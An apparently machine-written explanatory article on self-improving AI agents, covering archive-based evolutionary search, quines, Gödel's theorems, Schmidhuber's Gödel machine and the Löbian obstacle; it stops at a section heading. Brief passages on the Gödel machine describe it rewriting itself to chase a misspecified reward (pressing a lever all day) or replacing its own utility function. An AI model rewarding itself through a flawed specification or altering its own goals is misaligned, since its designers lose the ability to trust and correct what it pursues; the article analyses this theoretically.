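# Open-ended evolutionary search for self-improving AI agents, and the role of self-reference

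## Archives of agents and self-reference: the ideas needed

A self-improving AI agent is a program that changes its own design, checks whether the change helped, and builds on the result. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back through the mathematician I. J. Good, who speculated in the 1960s about machines that design more capable machines, to Kurt Gödel's work on formal logic in the early 1930s. The strictest version of the idea is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

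Proofs of that kind are unavailable for most practical software, so recent systems use tests instead. A language model edits the agent's code, the edited copy attempts a set of tasks, and the system uses the score to help decide what to do with the copy. Some of these systems also keep low-scoring copies in an archive and may start a later edit from any of them. This can help avoid failures that are common in searches that keep only the best copy.

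### What such an agent edits

A modern agent consists of a foundation model and a scaffold. The foundation model is a large pretrained model, usually a language model, that the agent calls to decide what to do next. The scaffold is the code around the model, which Ren and colleagues describe as prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent could in principle improve by changing either part, but most systems of interest here change only the scaffold.

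A coding agent is an agent whose tools let the model read, write and run code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a single system made of a code repository and one or more "frozen" foundation models, meaning that their weights are not updated during the search. The paper's starting agent has only a prompt, a tool that runs shell commands, and a tool that views and edits files.

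Self-modification here means that an agent produces an altered copy of itself. The agent receives its own repository and a description of a feature to add, such as an editing tool that replaces a few lines instead of a whole file. It edits this repository as it would any other. The result is a second repository, the child, and the parent stays unchanged.

The child calls the same model with the same weights, so any gain comes from using that model better. Such gains can be large. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Lite with one scaffold and 28.3% with another.

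It is hard to predict which edits will help. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool that suits one setup but confuses the agent in another. Researchers therefore run each child on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading. Two benchmarks recur throughout this field.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that professional developers screened. Each task is a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent has to edit the project's code to fix the problem. Hidden tests check both the fix and whether the edit broke anything else. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

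Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page describes Polyglot as 225 of the hardest exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Its public leaderboard allows two attempts and reveals the test results if the first attempt fails. Zhang and colleagues allow only one attempt, so their figures are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

### Why keep a design that scores worse

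Suppose that agent A solves 20% of the tasks. One edit turns A into D, which solves 25%, and no single edit to D improves it. A different edit turns A into B, which solves only 15%, perhaps because B has a more precise file editor that its prompts do not yet explain. A single edit to B's prompts then produces C, which solves 40%.

Greedy search continues only from the best variant found so far. Starting at A, it produces B and discards it because B scores 15 and A scores 20. It then produces D and continues from it. Every edit of D scores 25 or less, so the search ends at D, even with ten times the budget.

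With an archive, B is kept and the search may return to it. This makes C reachable, but finding it may still take many steps. Suppose one edit of B in ten gives C. If the search picks among A, B and D with equal chances, each step has a probability of 1/3 × 1/10 = 1/30 of producing C, so C takes 30 steps on average. If the search picks in proportion to score, B's share falls to 15/(20 + 15 + 25) = 1/4, and the average wait grows to 40 steps. Favouring high scorers is generally sensible, but here it delays the one discovery that matters. Both figures assume that the archive stays at three members, and each further dead end added to it would reduce B's share.

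An archive can also be slower than greedy search. If the route to C had run through D, with the same one-in-ten chance, greedy search would have needed about 10 steps from D and the score-weighted archive about 24. For coding agents, each step requires a benchmark run, which costs money. Keeping an archive therefore makes sense if we expect the scores to often be misleading about which agent to build on.

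People who study evolutionary search call a problem of that sort deceptive. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses the word for problems in which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm, following the score, will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Its example is the woven finger trap. The obvious move is to pull the fingers apart, but that only tightens the trap. One has to push them together first, which looks like the opposite of progress. A design like B, which scores poorly but lies on the way to something better, is called a stepping stone.

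Lehman and Stanley argue that a score can reward the stepping stones only if its designer knows them beforehand, which is less likely the more ambitious the goal is. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) describe the failure in terms of a landscape. Most search methods rely on small changes to good solutions leading to better ones, and this fails where the path to a higher peak crosses a valley of worse solutions.

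The numbers for A, B, C and D make this example deceptive by construction, so it does not establish that the space of agent designs is deceptive. Only experiments can settle whether real scaffolds behave like this.

### How earlier algorithms used an archive

The archive comes from work on evolving robots and game-playing programs, not on language models. Archive designs differ in what they store and in how they choose where to continue the search.

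Novelty search, Lehman and Stanley's own proposal, takes the radical course of ignoring the score. It stores past individuals whose behaviour was unusual when they appeared. For each new individual x it computes

ρ(x) = the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours,

where distance measures difference in behaviour, and the neighbours come from the current population and the archive together. An individual with ρ above a threshold enters the archive. The individuals with the highest ρ reproduce. So the archive serves as a record of where the search has already been, and its main job is to make old behaviour unrewarding.

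Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. The ordinary version of their algorithm rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, while novelty search rewarded them for finishing somewhere new. On the easier maze, both versions succeeded in all 40 runs, but the ordinary version needed 56,334 evaluations on average, compared with 18,274 for novelty search. On the harder maze, the ordinary version succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and random selection of parents succeeded in 4, so rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than chance.

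Mazes make novelty search look more effective than it generally is, however. *Quality Diversity* (2016), which compares several algorithms of this family, points out that a robot's final position is closely aligned with success, because a robot that keeps finishing in new places will eventually finish at the exit. Coding agents have no such measure. There are endless new ways to word a prompt, and most of them don't improve the agent.

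MAP-Elites, Mouret and Clune's algorithm, uses the score again, but only to compare solutions with similar features. The user picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their range into a grid. Each cell stores the best solution found so far with features in its range, so a slow heavy robot doesn't compete with a fast light one. At every step, the algorithm picks a filled cell at random, mutates the solution in it, measures the offspring's features and score, and puts the offspring in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution.

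In the four-design example, the outcome depends on the grid. If B falls in a different cell from A, it survives and the search can reach C. If they share a cell, A's 20 beats B's 15, and the search discards B, the stepping stone to C, as greedy search would. The approach therefore needs features that separate unusual but promising designs from failures, and somebody has to choose those features.

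Go-Explore uses an archive to explore a single long game. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) describes two faults of earlier learning algorithms. The algorithms lose track of promising places they once reached ("detachment"), and when they try to go back, their own random exploration stops them from getting there ("derailment"). Go-Explore groups similar game states into cells and stores the best sequence of actions it has found for reaching each cell. It picks a cell at random, using heuristics to favour promising ones, returns there without exploring on the way, and only then explores. It adds any new cells to the archive and replaces a stored route when it finds a better one.

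On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, the final system averaged 43,791 points, against a previous best of 11,618. On Pitfall it averaged 6,954 points, where earlier algorithms had scored nothing under the same test conditions. Part of the gain came because Ecoffet and colleagues could save and restore the state of the simulated game, so the system could return to an earlier point without replaying the moves that led there. Archives of coding agents have the same advantage, since going back to an old variant only takes a saved copy of its files.

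*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolves the problems as well as the agents that solve them. Its problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. POET keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of a course and the controller that is learning to walk it. A course may produce altered copies once its controller scores at least 200 on it, which roughly means reaching the end. POET admits a new course only if its controller starts with a score between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy, and gives priority to courses unlike the existing ones. When the list is full, the oldest courses drop out first. POET also periodically tests each controller on the other courses and replaces a course's current controller if another does better.

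The stepping stones appear in those transfers. Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had invented and solved, where a solution needs a score of 230, and trained new walkers on them from scratch with the same learning method. The best of five attempts on each course scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to advance to the first serious obstacle and stop, since falling loses 100 points and standing still loses almost none. Like design D, they were in a position where each small change makes the result worse.

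### When a search counts as open-ended

The POET paper called its search open-ended, and the term is now used for archive-based search generally. For a long time it meant little more than "keeps producing interesting things". *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition specific enough to dispute. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer.

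Their formal version imagines an observer who watches the products arrive one by one and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting product number T after having seen the first t products, and E for the average over chance. The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a still later T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

However much the observer has seen, something less predictable lies further ahead. The system is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

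E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is learnable if having seen more of it always helps an observer predict what comes next. Novelty and learnability are in tension, and a television set shows why both are needed. A screen of random noise is learnable up to a point, but once the observer knows the statistics of the noise, nothing on the screen is new. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary, unrelated channels, there is plenty of novelty, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the system is not learnable.

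Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a machine that keeps designing new aircraft. It is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for an alien expert who finds nothing new in them. Open-endedness also depends on the period considered. They cite AdA, an agent trained on a huge space of simulated tasks, whose novelty levelled off after about a month of training, and call such a system finitely open-ended. A system can also be open-ended within a narrow domain. They count AlphaGo, which played only Go, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised human players and that those players could learn from.

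These conditions do not involve benchmark scores. An archive of coding agents could improve its scores steadily through near-identical tweaks and fail the novelty condition, or it could produce surprising and instructive designs while its scores stayed flat. Zhang and colleagues cite the definition, but their headline results are scores. Checking whether an archive meets the definition would require measuring an observer's prediction errors over the archive's history. The term "open-ended search" is usually used more loosely, for a search intended to keep producing new and useful variants instead of settling on one, and a search can be built with that intention without meeting the definition.

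### Programs and formulas that refer to themselves

Self-reference, the other half of the background, occurs when a statement or program refers to, contains or operates on a description of itself. The simplest working example is a quine, a program that prints its own source code.

The obvious attempt fails. A program of the form "print the following text", with its own full text in quotation marks, would need that text to include the quotation, which would need to include the quotation again, and so on forever. The way out is to store a template with a gap and fill the gap with the template. In Python:

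```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The part in quotation marks is the template, and `%r` marks the gap. The last instruction, `print(s % s)`, inserts a quoted copy of the template into the gap, turns the doubled `%%` into a single `%`, and prints the result, which matches the line above character for character.

The trick is to use the same text both as a pattern to follow and as raw material to copy. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, note that John von Neumann used the same arrangement in the late 1940s for a theoretical machine that builds copies of itself. One component builds whatever a blueprint describes, another duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller runs the two in order, so the offspring gets both a body and a blueprint. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation,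 guarantees that programs with access to their own description exist in general, so the Python line doesn't depend on a peculiarity of Python.

Gödel had found the logical counterpart in 1931. His first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements. If such a system is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), has axioms that a computer could list, and can express basic arithmetic, then there is a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor refute.

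Gödel's proof needed a formula that refers to itself, but formulas of arithmetic are only about numbers. He therefore gave every formula a code number. Suppose the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 2. The formula "0 = 0" is then the sequence 1, 2, 1, which can be turned into a single number by using its terms as exponents of successive primes: 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since 90 factorises into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the formula from it. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they get code numbers as well. "The proof with code number p proves the formula with code number n" is then a statement about the numbers p and n that a calculation can check and arithmetic can express.

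The last step repeats the template trick with the template "the formula you get by putting the number x into the gap of formula number x has no proof". This template also has a code number, t. Putting t into the template's own gap, x, gives a formula G. G is about the formula you get by putting t into the gap of formula number t, which is G itself, so G amounts to "G has no proof".

If the system proved G, it could verify the proof by calculation and would therefore also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system thus cannot prove G, and this makes G true. The system also cannot refute G, provided it never proves that a proof exists when none does. This condition is slightly stronger than consistency, but in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a modified formula for which consistency is enough. The sentence "This proposition cannot be proved", which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang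 associate with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, belongs to the first. The second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

Writers on self-improving agents use "self-reference" for G, for the Python line, and for the much more ordinary case of a coding agent that edits its own files. These are easy to confuse. G is a formula about its own provability. It does nothing, and it is interesting because of what it implies about the system it belongs to. The Python line contains a complete description of itself, so it can print that description without looking anything up, but it doesn't change itself.

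A coding agent needs neither construction. It finds its source code in a folder, as any other program could, and the operating system does the copying. Unlike G and the Python line, it can change the code it finds. But its description of itself is incomplete. The files contain the scaffold but not the weights of the foundation model, which does most of the reasoning. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, they also omit the code that runs the archive.

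These differences determine which theorems apply. Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, so it matters for an agent that requires a proof before each rewrite. It does not limit the share of programming tasks that an edited scaffold can solve. Complete access to its own structure matters more for an agent that relies on tests. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that complete self-modification requires a system to recover and alter an adequate description of its own relevant structure. If the language model itself is to improve, that description must cover its parameters, and they find no evidence that current models have such access.

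## The Gödel machine: rewriting one's own code after a proof

A Gödel machine has complete access to its own program but must produce a proof before every change. Schmidhuber set out the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and revised the paper several times, up to a fifth version in 2006. The design is a mathematical specification, not working software, so most of what follows describes what such a program would do if somebody built it.

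### The program and its goal

The machine has a single life of T time steps. Its state s is a string of bits that holds everything in its memory. At each step the hardware carries out one elementary operation, which changes s. Parts of s hold a clock, inputs from the environment, and outputs, and another part, p, is the software.

At the start, p consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher that run side by side. The solver interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The searcher looks for ways to improve p. Since the searcher is part of p, an improvement may change or delete the searcher.

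A utility function u defines what counts as an improvement. Schmidhuber's standard choice is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where r(t) is the reward at step t, Env is the state of the environment, and E is the average over the ways in which the environment might respond. The designer may choose a different function, such as reward in the worst case, as long as a formula can express it.

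Because the sum includes rewards until the end of the machine's life, a change that lowers reward now can still count as an improvement. The sum also reflects the reward lost to proof search, since the solver could have used the same steps to earn reward.

### What the axioms describe

To prove anything about its future, the machine needs axioms about itself and its surroundings. The hardware axioms describe how each operation changes the state. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the instruction pointer, a number that records which instruction comes next, increases by one at each step unless a jump is due or the number has reached its maximum. The reward axioms specify what resources operations use and which inputs count as reward. In one example, total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input is 11.

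The environment axioms restrict how inputs can depend on the machine's earlier outputs. They can be very weak (the environment follows some computable probability distribution) or very strong (it is completely predictable). Other axioms define u and supply ordinary arithmetic and probability theory. The initial-state axioms give the contents of memory at step 1, including p.

The axioms in this last group describe p and are also part of it. To resolve this apparent circularity, p uses the same method as the Python quine. It contains a procedure that can compute any requested part of its original text, so it doesn't need to store a second copy of itself. Each axiom then takes a form like "bits 7 to 9 of the state at step 1 were 010", with the procedure filling in the bits.

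Schmidhuber also lets the machine turn observations into theorems, because a machine that learns needs more than axioms about step 1. A special instruction reads part of the current memory and adds a line to the proof, for example that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. This lets the machine use inputs from the environment in its proofs. The instruction does nothing if the bits might change while it reads them, as with the instruction pointer, which changes many times during any attempt to read it.

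### From a candidate rewrite to its execution

A variable called switchprog holds the candidate rewrite, which is a program that would alter p. The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques to find a switchprog and a proof that running it is worthwhile. A proof technique can extend the current proof only by adding an axiom, adding an observation, or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines. Every line is therefore correct relative to the axioms, and the finished proof needs no separate verification.

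A proof technique can also call an instruction named check(), which works as follows:

1. It tests whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem" about the current switchprog and some future time t₁.
2. It tests whether enough time remains before t₁ to make the switch.
3. If so, it sets a bit called switchbit from 0 to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁, and hands control to switchprog.

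Nothing else in the initial program can set this bit or start switchprog. Once started, switchprog may overwrite everything except memory that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

The target theorem has the form

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ].

This means that at time t₁, the machine can expect more reward over the rest of its life if it runs switchprog than if it continues with p unchanged. t₁ is in the future because checking the proof and making the switch take time, during which the state keeps changing.

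### What the Global Optimality Theorem establishes

The machine compares one rewrite at a time with its present program, using a computationally demanding test, and adopts the rewrite if it is better. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to address the concern that this is only greedy search. The theorem assumes consistent axioms and allows any utility function that a formula can express. It states that whenever the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved a target theorem, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later.

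The proof takes only a few lines. If switchbit stays at 0, the machine keeps running p, which keeps searching for other rewrites. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore already includes the value of any rewrites the searcher would later find and carry out. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not prove it.

For example, suppose 1,000 steps remain and the present program earns 1 unit of reward per step. The searcher has found a modest rewrite that would earn 2 per step but would delete the searcher. If the search continued for 100 more steps, it would find a major rewrite that earns 10 per step. Ignoring the cost of switching, the modest rewrite is worth 2 × 1,000 = 2,000, while waiting is worth 100 × 1 + 900 × 10 = 9,100. The target theorem is therefore false for the modest rewrite, and the machine waits. A greedy program would take the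 modest rewrite because it earns more per step than the present program.

If the modest rewrite keeps the searcher, switching to it is worth 100 × 2 + 900 × 10 = 9,200. This exceeds 9,100, so the modest rewrite now qualifies, and the major one can follow.

Now suppose again that the modest rewrite deletes the searcher, but that finding the major rewrite would take another 950 steps. Waiting is worth 950 × 1 + 50 × 10 = 1,450, which is less than the 2,000 from taking the modest rewrite now. The machine should take the modest rewrite, even though it will then never get the major one, which is far better.

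So "globally optimal" describes only the decision to switch now instead of continuing the present search. The new program need not be the best possible one. In a popular account for Serious Science, Schmidhuber made the stronger claim that the proof implies no alternative rewrite is even better. In the last example there is a better rewrite, but switching without waiting for it is still the right choice.

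Consistent axioms can still be false. For example, a reward axiom might wrongly assign 3 units to pressing a lever that yields no reward. This need not contradict any other axiom, and the machine could then prove that it should rewrite itself to press the lever all day. A rewrite is a real gain only if what the machine proves about utility is true, which depends on whether the designer described the hardware, the rewards and the environment correctly. A false axiom may also contradict a later observation, and in ordinary logic a contradiction makes every statement provable, including every target theorem. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of this trouble, since a single failure does not contradict a prediction that was less than certain.

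Under those conditions, a Gödel machine would not need an archive to escape the trap in the four-design example, where the weak design B led to the strong design C. Starting from A, it could rewrite itself into B if it could prove that the later gain from C would outweigh the temporary loss.

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version in which "≥" replaces ">", so the machine may rewrite itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse. This is easier to prove, but the optimality theorem then guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting.

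### Why there is no separate meta-level

Programs that learn how to learn usually have a fixed top layer. One layer solves the tasks, another improves the first, and the programmer writes the top layer by hand. Adding a layer to improve that one leaves the new layer fixed instead. In a Gödel machine, the code that searches for improvements can also rewrite itself, so no layer is fixed.

The target theorem concerns one rewrite, but the utility in it covers the rest of the machine's life. This is Schmidhuber's reply to the objection that the rewritten program could ruin itself at the next opportunity. If switchprog would install a careless searcher that later accepts harmful changes, the expected harm lowers the left-hand side of the inequality. Schmidhuber writes that the meta-levels "are collapsed into one", because a proof that the rewrite is useful already accounts for its effects on all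 later rewrites.

The same reasoning applies to the utility function, which is also part of the software. The machine could replace it with one that assigns huge rewards for nothing, but it would first have to prove that the replacement is useful according to the current function. In most cases it isn't, because a program that pursues imaginary rewards tends to earn fewer real ones.

All this makes the first proof very difficult. It has to cover the behaviour of a successor that will also act on proofs. If the successor uses the same axioms, the machine needs some justification for relying on what those axioms prove. Later writers called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

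### An easy case

For some rewrites, the proof looks manageable. Suppose the machine earns 1 unit of reward for each task it completes. Each task takes the solver 1,000 steps, 400 of them in a sorting routine, and the solver has 10¹² steps left. The candidate switchprog replaces the routine with one that needs 200 steps, and making the switch takes a million steps.

Without the change, the solver completes 10¹² / 1,000 = 1 billion tasks. With it, a task takes 800 steps, and the solver completes (10¹² − 10⁶) / 800, or about 1.25 billion. The million steps subtracted here would be enough for 1,250 tasks at 800 steps each.

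A proof must show that the new routine gives the same output as the old one on every input that can occur, and that the new routine never needs more than 200 steps. Both claims are about code and in principle follow from the hardware axioms. The proof must also account for what the machine gives up by not waiting. This part can rest on the fact that the change doesn't alter the searcher, so the machine will still find the later rewrites it would have found anyway, at worst a little later.

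Schmidhuber's own example is a subroutine of the proof searcher. He argues that doubling its speed will certainly be worth the time it takes, if that time is negligible compared with the machine's lifetime. The machine only has to show which of the two utilities is higher, without calculating either. Unlike the sorting example, his also requires the premise that finding proofs sooner leads to more reward.

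In another of his examples, the solver starts as AIXI(t,l), Marcus Hutter's very general method, which has an extremely long set-up phase before it acts. If the environment gives a reward for every press of a lever, there is a short proof that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. If repeating one action forever is the best strategy, the machine may delete most of its software. The short survey *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), on the field's history and prospects, mentions that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be optimal.

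These cases show that provable improvements exist. But Schmidhuber chose the tasks and axioms so that the proofs would be short, and he doesn't estimate how often such cases would arise for a realistic program.

### The price of finding a proof

The simplest way to look for a proof is to go through all possible proofs in order of length, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's initial searcher instead goes through proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, because a short program can sometimes write a very long proof. He calls the method Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS) and bases it on an earlier search method by Leonid Levin.

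BIOPS gives every proof technique w a prior probability P(w). If the programming language has K instructions, a technique of l instructions can have the probability K⁻ˡ, which favors shorter techniques. The search runs in phases i = 1, 2, 3, .... In phase i, it runs each technique with P(w) ≥ 2⁻ⁱ for at most 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, then undoes the technique's changes to temporary storage. Each technique's step limit is therefore proportional to its prior probability and doubles with each phase.

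Schmidhuber proves that BIOPS has the best possible order of complexity. If some technique w can prove theorems of difficulty k in f(k) steps, BIOPS needs at most a constant times f(k) / P(w) steps. The factor 1/P(w) does not depend on k, so the complexity is O(f(k)).

That factor can be very large. In a language with 16 instructions, a technique that is five instructions long has a prior probability of 16⁻⁵ = 2⁻²⁰, so 1/P(w) is 1,048,576. If the technique needs 1,000 steps when run alone, it first gets enough time in phase 30, where its share is 2³⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ = 1,024 steps. By the end of that phase the search may have used almost 2³¹ steps, or about 2 billion, which would take about two seconds on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

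With ten instructions, the prior probability is 2⁻⁴⁰ and the same calculation gives up to 26 days. With fifteen, it gives about 75,000 years. A technique that proves something useful about a whole learning system would probably be longer than that, unless the language has powerful instructions built in.

Schmidhuber criticises Levin's and Hutter's methods for constant-factor slowdowns, typically greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which those methods can never remove because their search procedures are fixed. A Gödel machine could remove the slowdown by proving that a faster searcher is better and installing it. He also describes an extension that spends half of its time on proof techniques that build on the most recent successful one, so later proofs may take less computation.

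The original searcher still has to find the first useful proof at its original speed. If that takes longer than the machine's lifetime, the machine never benefits from its ability to remove the constant. Schmidhuber in effect acknowledges this at the end of the paper, where he asks which generally useful theorems a builder should add as axioms so that the searcher does not have to derive them.

### Improvements without a proof

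Schmidhuber concedes that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing resources must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to the machine's axioms, and some of the true statements they cannot prove may be about useful rewrites. One can also construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem. A machine with limited resources misses more improvements because it has to find each proof within its available time and memory. Schmidhuber does not accept that only trivial improvements are provable, a conclusion some draw from Rice's theorem about the undecidability of program behaviour.

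He thinks the limits he concedes should not worry us, because people face them too. He writes in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that if there is no provably useful way to rewrite the software, "then humans will not find one either". This is true of provably useful rewrites, almost by definition, but people often adopt changes without proof. An engineer who finds a new version faster on a thousand jobs will usually install it, and will usually be right to do so.

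A Gödel machine can make some use of this kind of evidence. It can record the results of a thousand trials as observations and use the axioms of probability to prove that the *expected* reward of the new version is higher. The derivation must be certain, but its conclusion can be an uncertain forecast. Schmidhuber makes this point in reply to the objection that formal proof has no place in an uncertain world.

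The difficulty then moves to the environment axioms, which must be true and strong enough to connect past trials with future reward. For a modern coding agent, they would need to cover the behaviour of a foundation model and the bug reports that people will file next year. It is hard to see what useful axioms would look like.

Schmidhuber had used tests before he turned to proofs. In the 1990s he and his colleagues built learners that modified their own policies under what they called the success-story algorithm. At certain times the algorithm reviewed the learner's self-modifications and undid those that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older algorithm only measured how useful past changes had been.

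Schmidhuber's main argument against relying on tests is that the machine has only one life, so fully testing one lifelong strategy would leave no time to try another. A proof can show that a change is worthwhile before the machine makes it. Coding agents avoid part of this problem because an experimenter can copy them and run each copy on the same benchmark, which allows the Darwin Gödel Machine to replace proofs with tests. But a benchmark covers only a sample of tasks, not everything the agent will do later, including the changes it will make to itself.

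### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss institute IDSIA, tried to turn the specification into software. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) wrote that they knew of no previous full implementation and that their own was still in progress.

They found the original specification awkward to program. A utility that adds up rewards over future time steps is hard to compute directly. The target theorem includes switchbit but not switchprog, so the connection between them is implicit. Schmidhuber had also not specified how the state should encode the environment, its probabilities, the lifetime and the rewards.

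Their solution uses continuations, a standard device in programming languages such as Scheme. A call stack records how a program got to its present point. A continuation represents what it will do next. If c is a continuation, u(s, c) is the expected reward from running c in state s: the reward in s plus the expected utility of whatever state and continuation come after the next instruction. The revised target theorem is

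u(s, "wait until t, then run switchprog") > u(s, "run the scheduler"),

where the scheduler is the routine that alternates between solver and searcher. Both sides use the utility function of the machine that does the evaluating, and never the one that a rewrite would install. Otherwise a rewrite could justify itself by changing the standard.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways to establish this inequality, and the "family" in their title consists of the possible mixtures of the two. One is to generate theorems from the axioms until one matches. The other is to start with a candidate, such as a compiler-style optimisation, and run both continuations on a copy of the machine's state until the inequality is shown to be true or false or time runs out. The second way is close to testing, but where the axioms determine what will happen, running a program is a valid way to prove what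 it does, and sometimes the fastest.

They also argue that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. The searcher might take half of the processing time, but a computer twice as fast makes up for that, and the searcher may then improve the program. Whether the addition is harmless depends on the utility function, though, and they warn that a machine with a badly chosen one will turn itself into a poor program. The argument also ignores what the original program could have done with the faster computer.

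The two published another paper on the implementation in 2012. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview about the state of the project, on which Steunebrink was by then also working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. At that point the project had produced Sleight, a programming system with its own virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs programs). A program in Sleight can inspect and change its own variables, call stack and source code while it runs. Sleight divides execution into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gave a program about 50 million opportunities per second to examine itself on an ordinary desktop computer. A program could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine.

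Steunebrink regarded self-inspection at any time as a solved problem, but the proofs still posed difficulties. He was still working on how to encode the rules of the virtual machine in a program that runs on it, which is roughly the job of the hardware axioms. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would cope with code that contains the prover itself and runs while they reason about it, since they usually assume that the object of their reasoning does not change. He also named Löb's theorem, the source of the Löbian obstacle, as a possible theoretical hurdle.

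Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview reports a case in which the system found a rewrite, proved it useful and carried it out. The paper presented the work as evidence that a Gödel machine "is not as hard as it may seem at first sight" to implement. That claim held for self-inspection, which a coding agent now gets by opening its own files. In 2013, Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was not too optimistic about programming an "ultimate algorithm", starting it and waiting. He was also working on a system that people would teach, test and correct as it grew.

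## The Löbian obstacle: trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

Before a Gödel machine can approve a successor that also acts on proofs, it needs a reason to trust proofs that the successor has yet to find. Löb's theorem (1955) implies that the machine cannot prove that everything its own axioms prove is true, unless those axioms are inconsistent. It therefore cannot use this as its reason to trust a successor with the same axioms.

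Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft paper. The abstract in its announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. The design therefore repeats across generations, like tiles on a floor.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory of the kind that Gödel's theorems cover, and write □φ for the formula of arithmetic that amounts to "T has a proof of φ". Anyone who thinks that T proves only truths will accept □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Call this the soundness statement for φ. Löb's theorem says when T itself can prove it:

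If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove the soundness statement only for sentences it can prove anyway. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself about a statement "except when it already knows the answer".

The proof uses a relative of Gödel's sentence G. G amounts to "G has no proof". The new sentence, L, amounts to "if L has a proof, then φ". Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T can reason as follows:

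1. If L has a proof, T can check that proof and so can also prove that L has one. Together with L, this gives a proof of φ. Therefore □L → □φ.
2. With the soundness statement for φ, this becomes □L → φ.
3. That is exactly what L amounts to, so T has now proved L.
4. T can check this proof, which gives □L.
5. φ follows from lines 2 and 4.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, its soundness statement is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which is the statement that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if T also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

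Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T has no proof of φ, which means that adding "not φ" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, comes close to proving its own consistency. It has infinitely many axioms, but every proof uses only finitely many of them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* points out that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its axioms, and can also prove that it has such a proof for every finite set. But ZFC cannot go from "ZFC proves that this set is consistent" to "this set is consistent" for all finite sets at once.

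### Why a parent cannot approve its own copy

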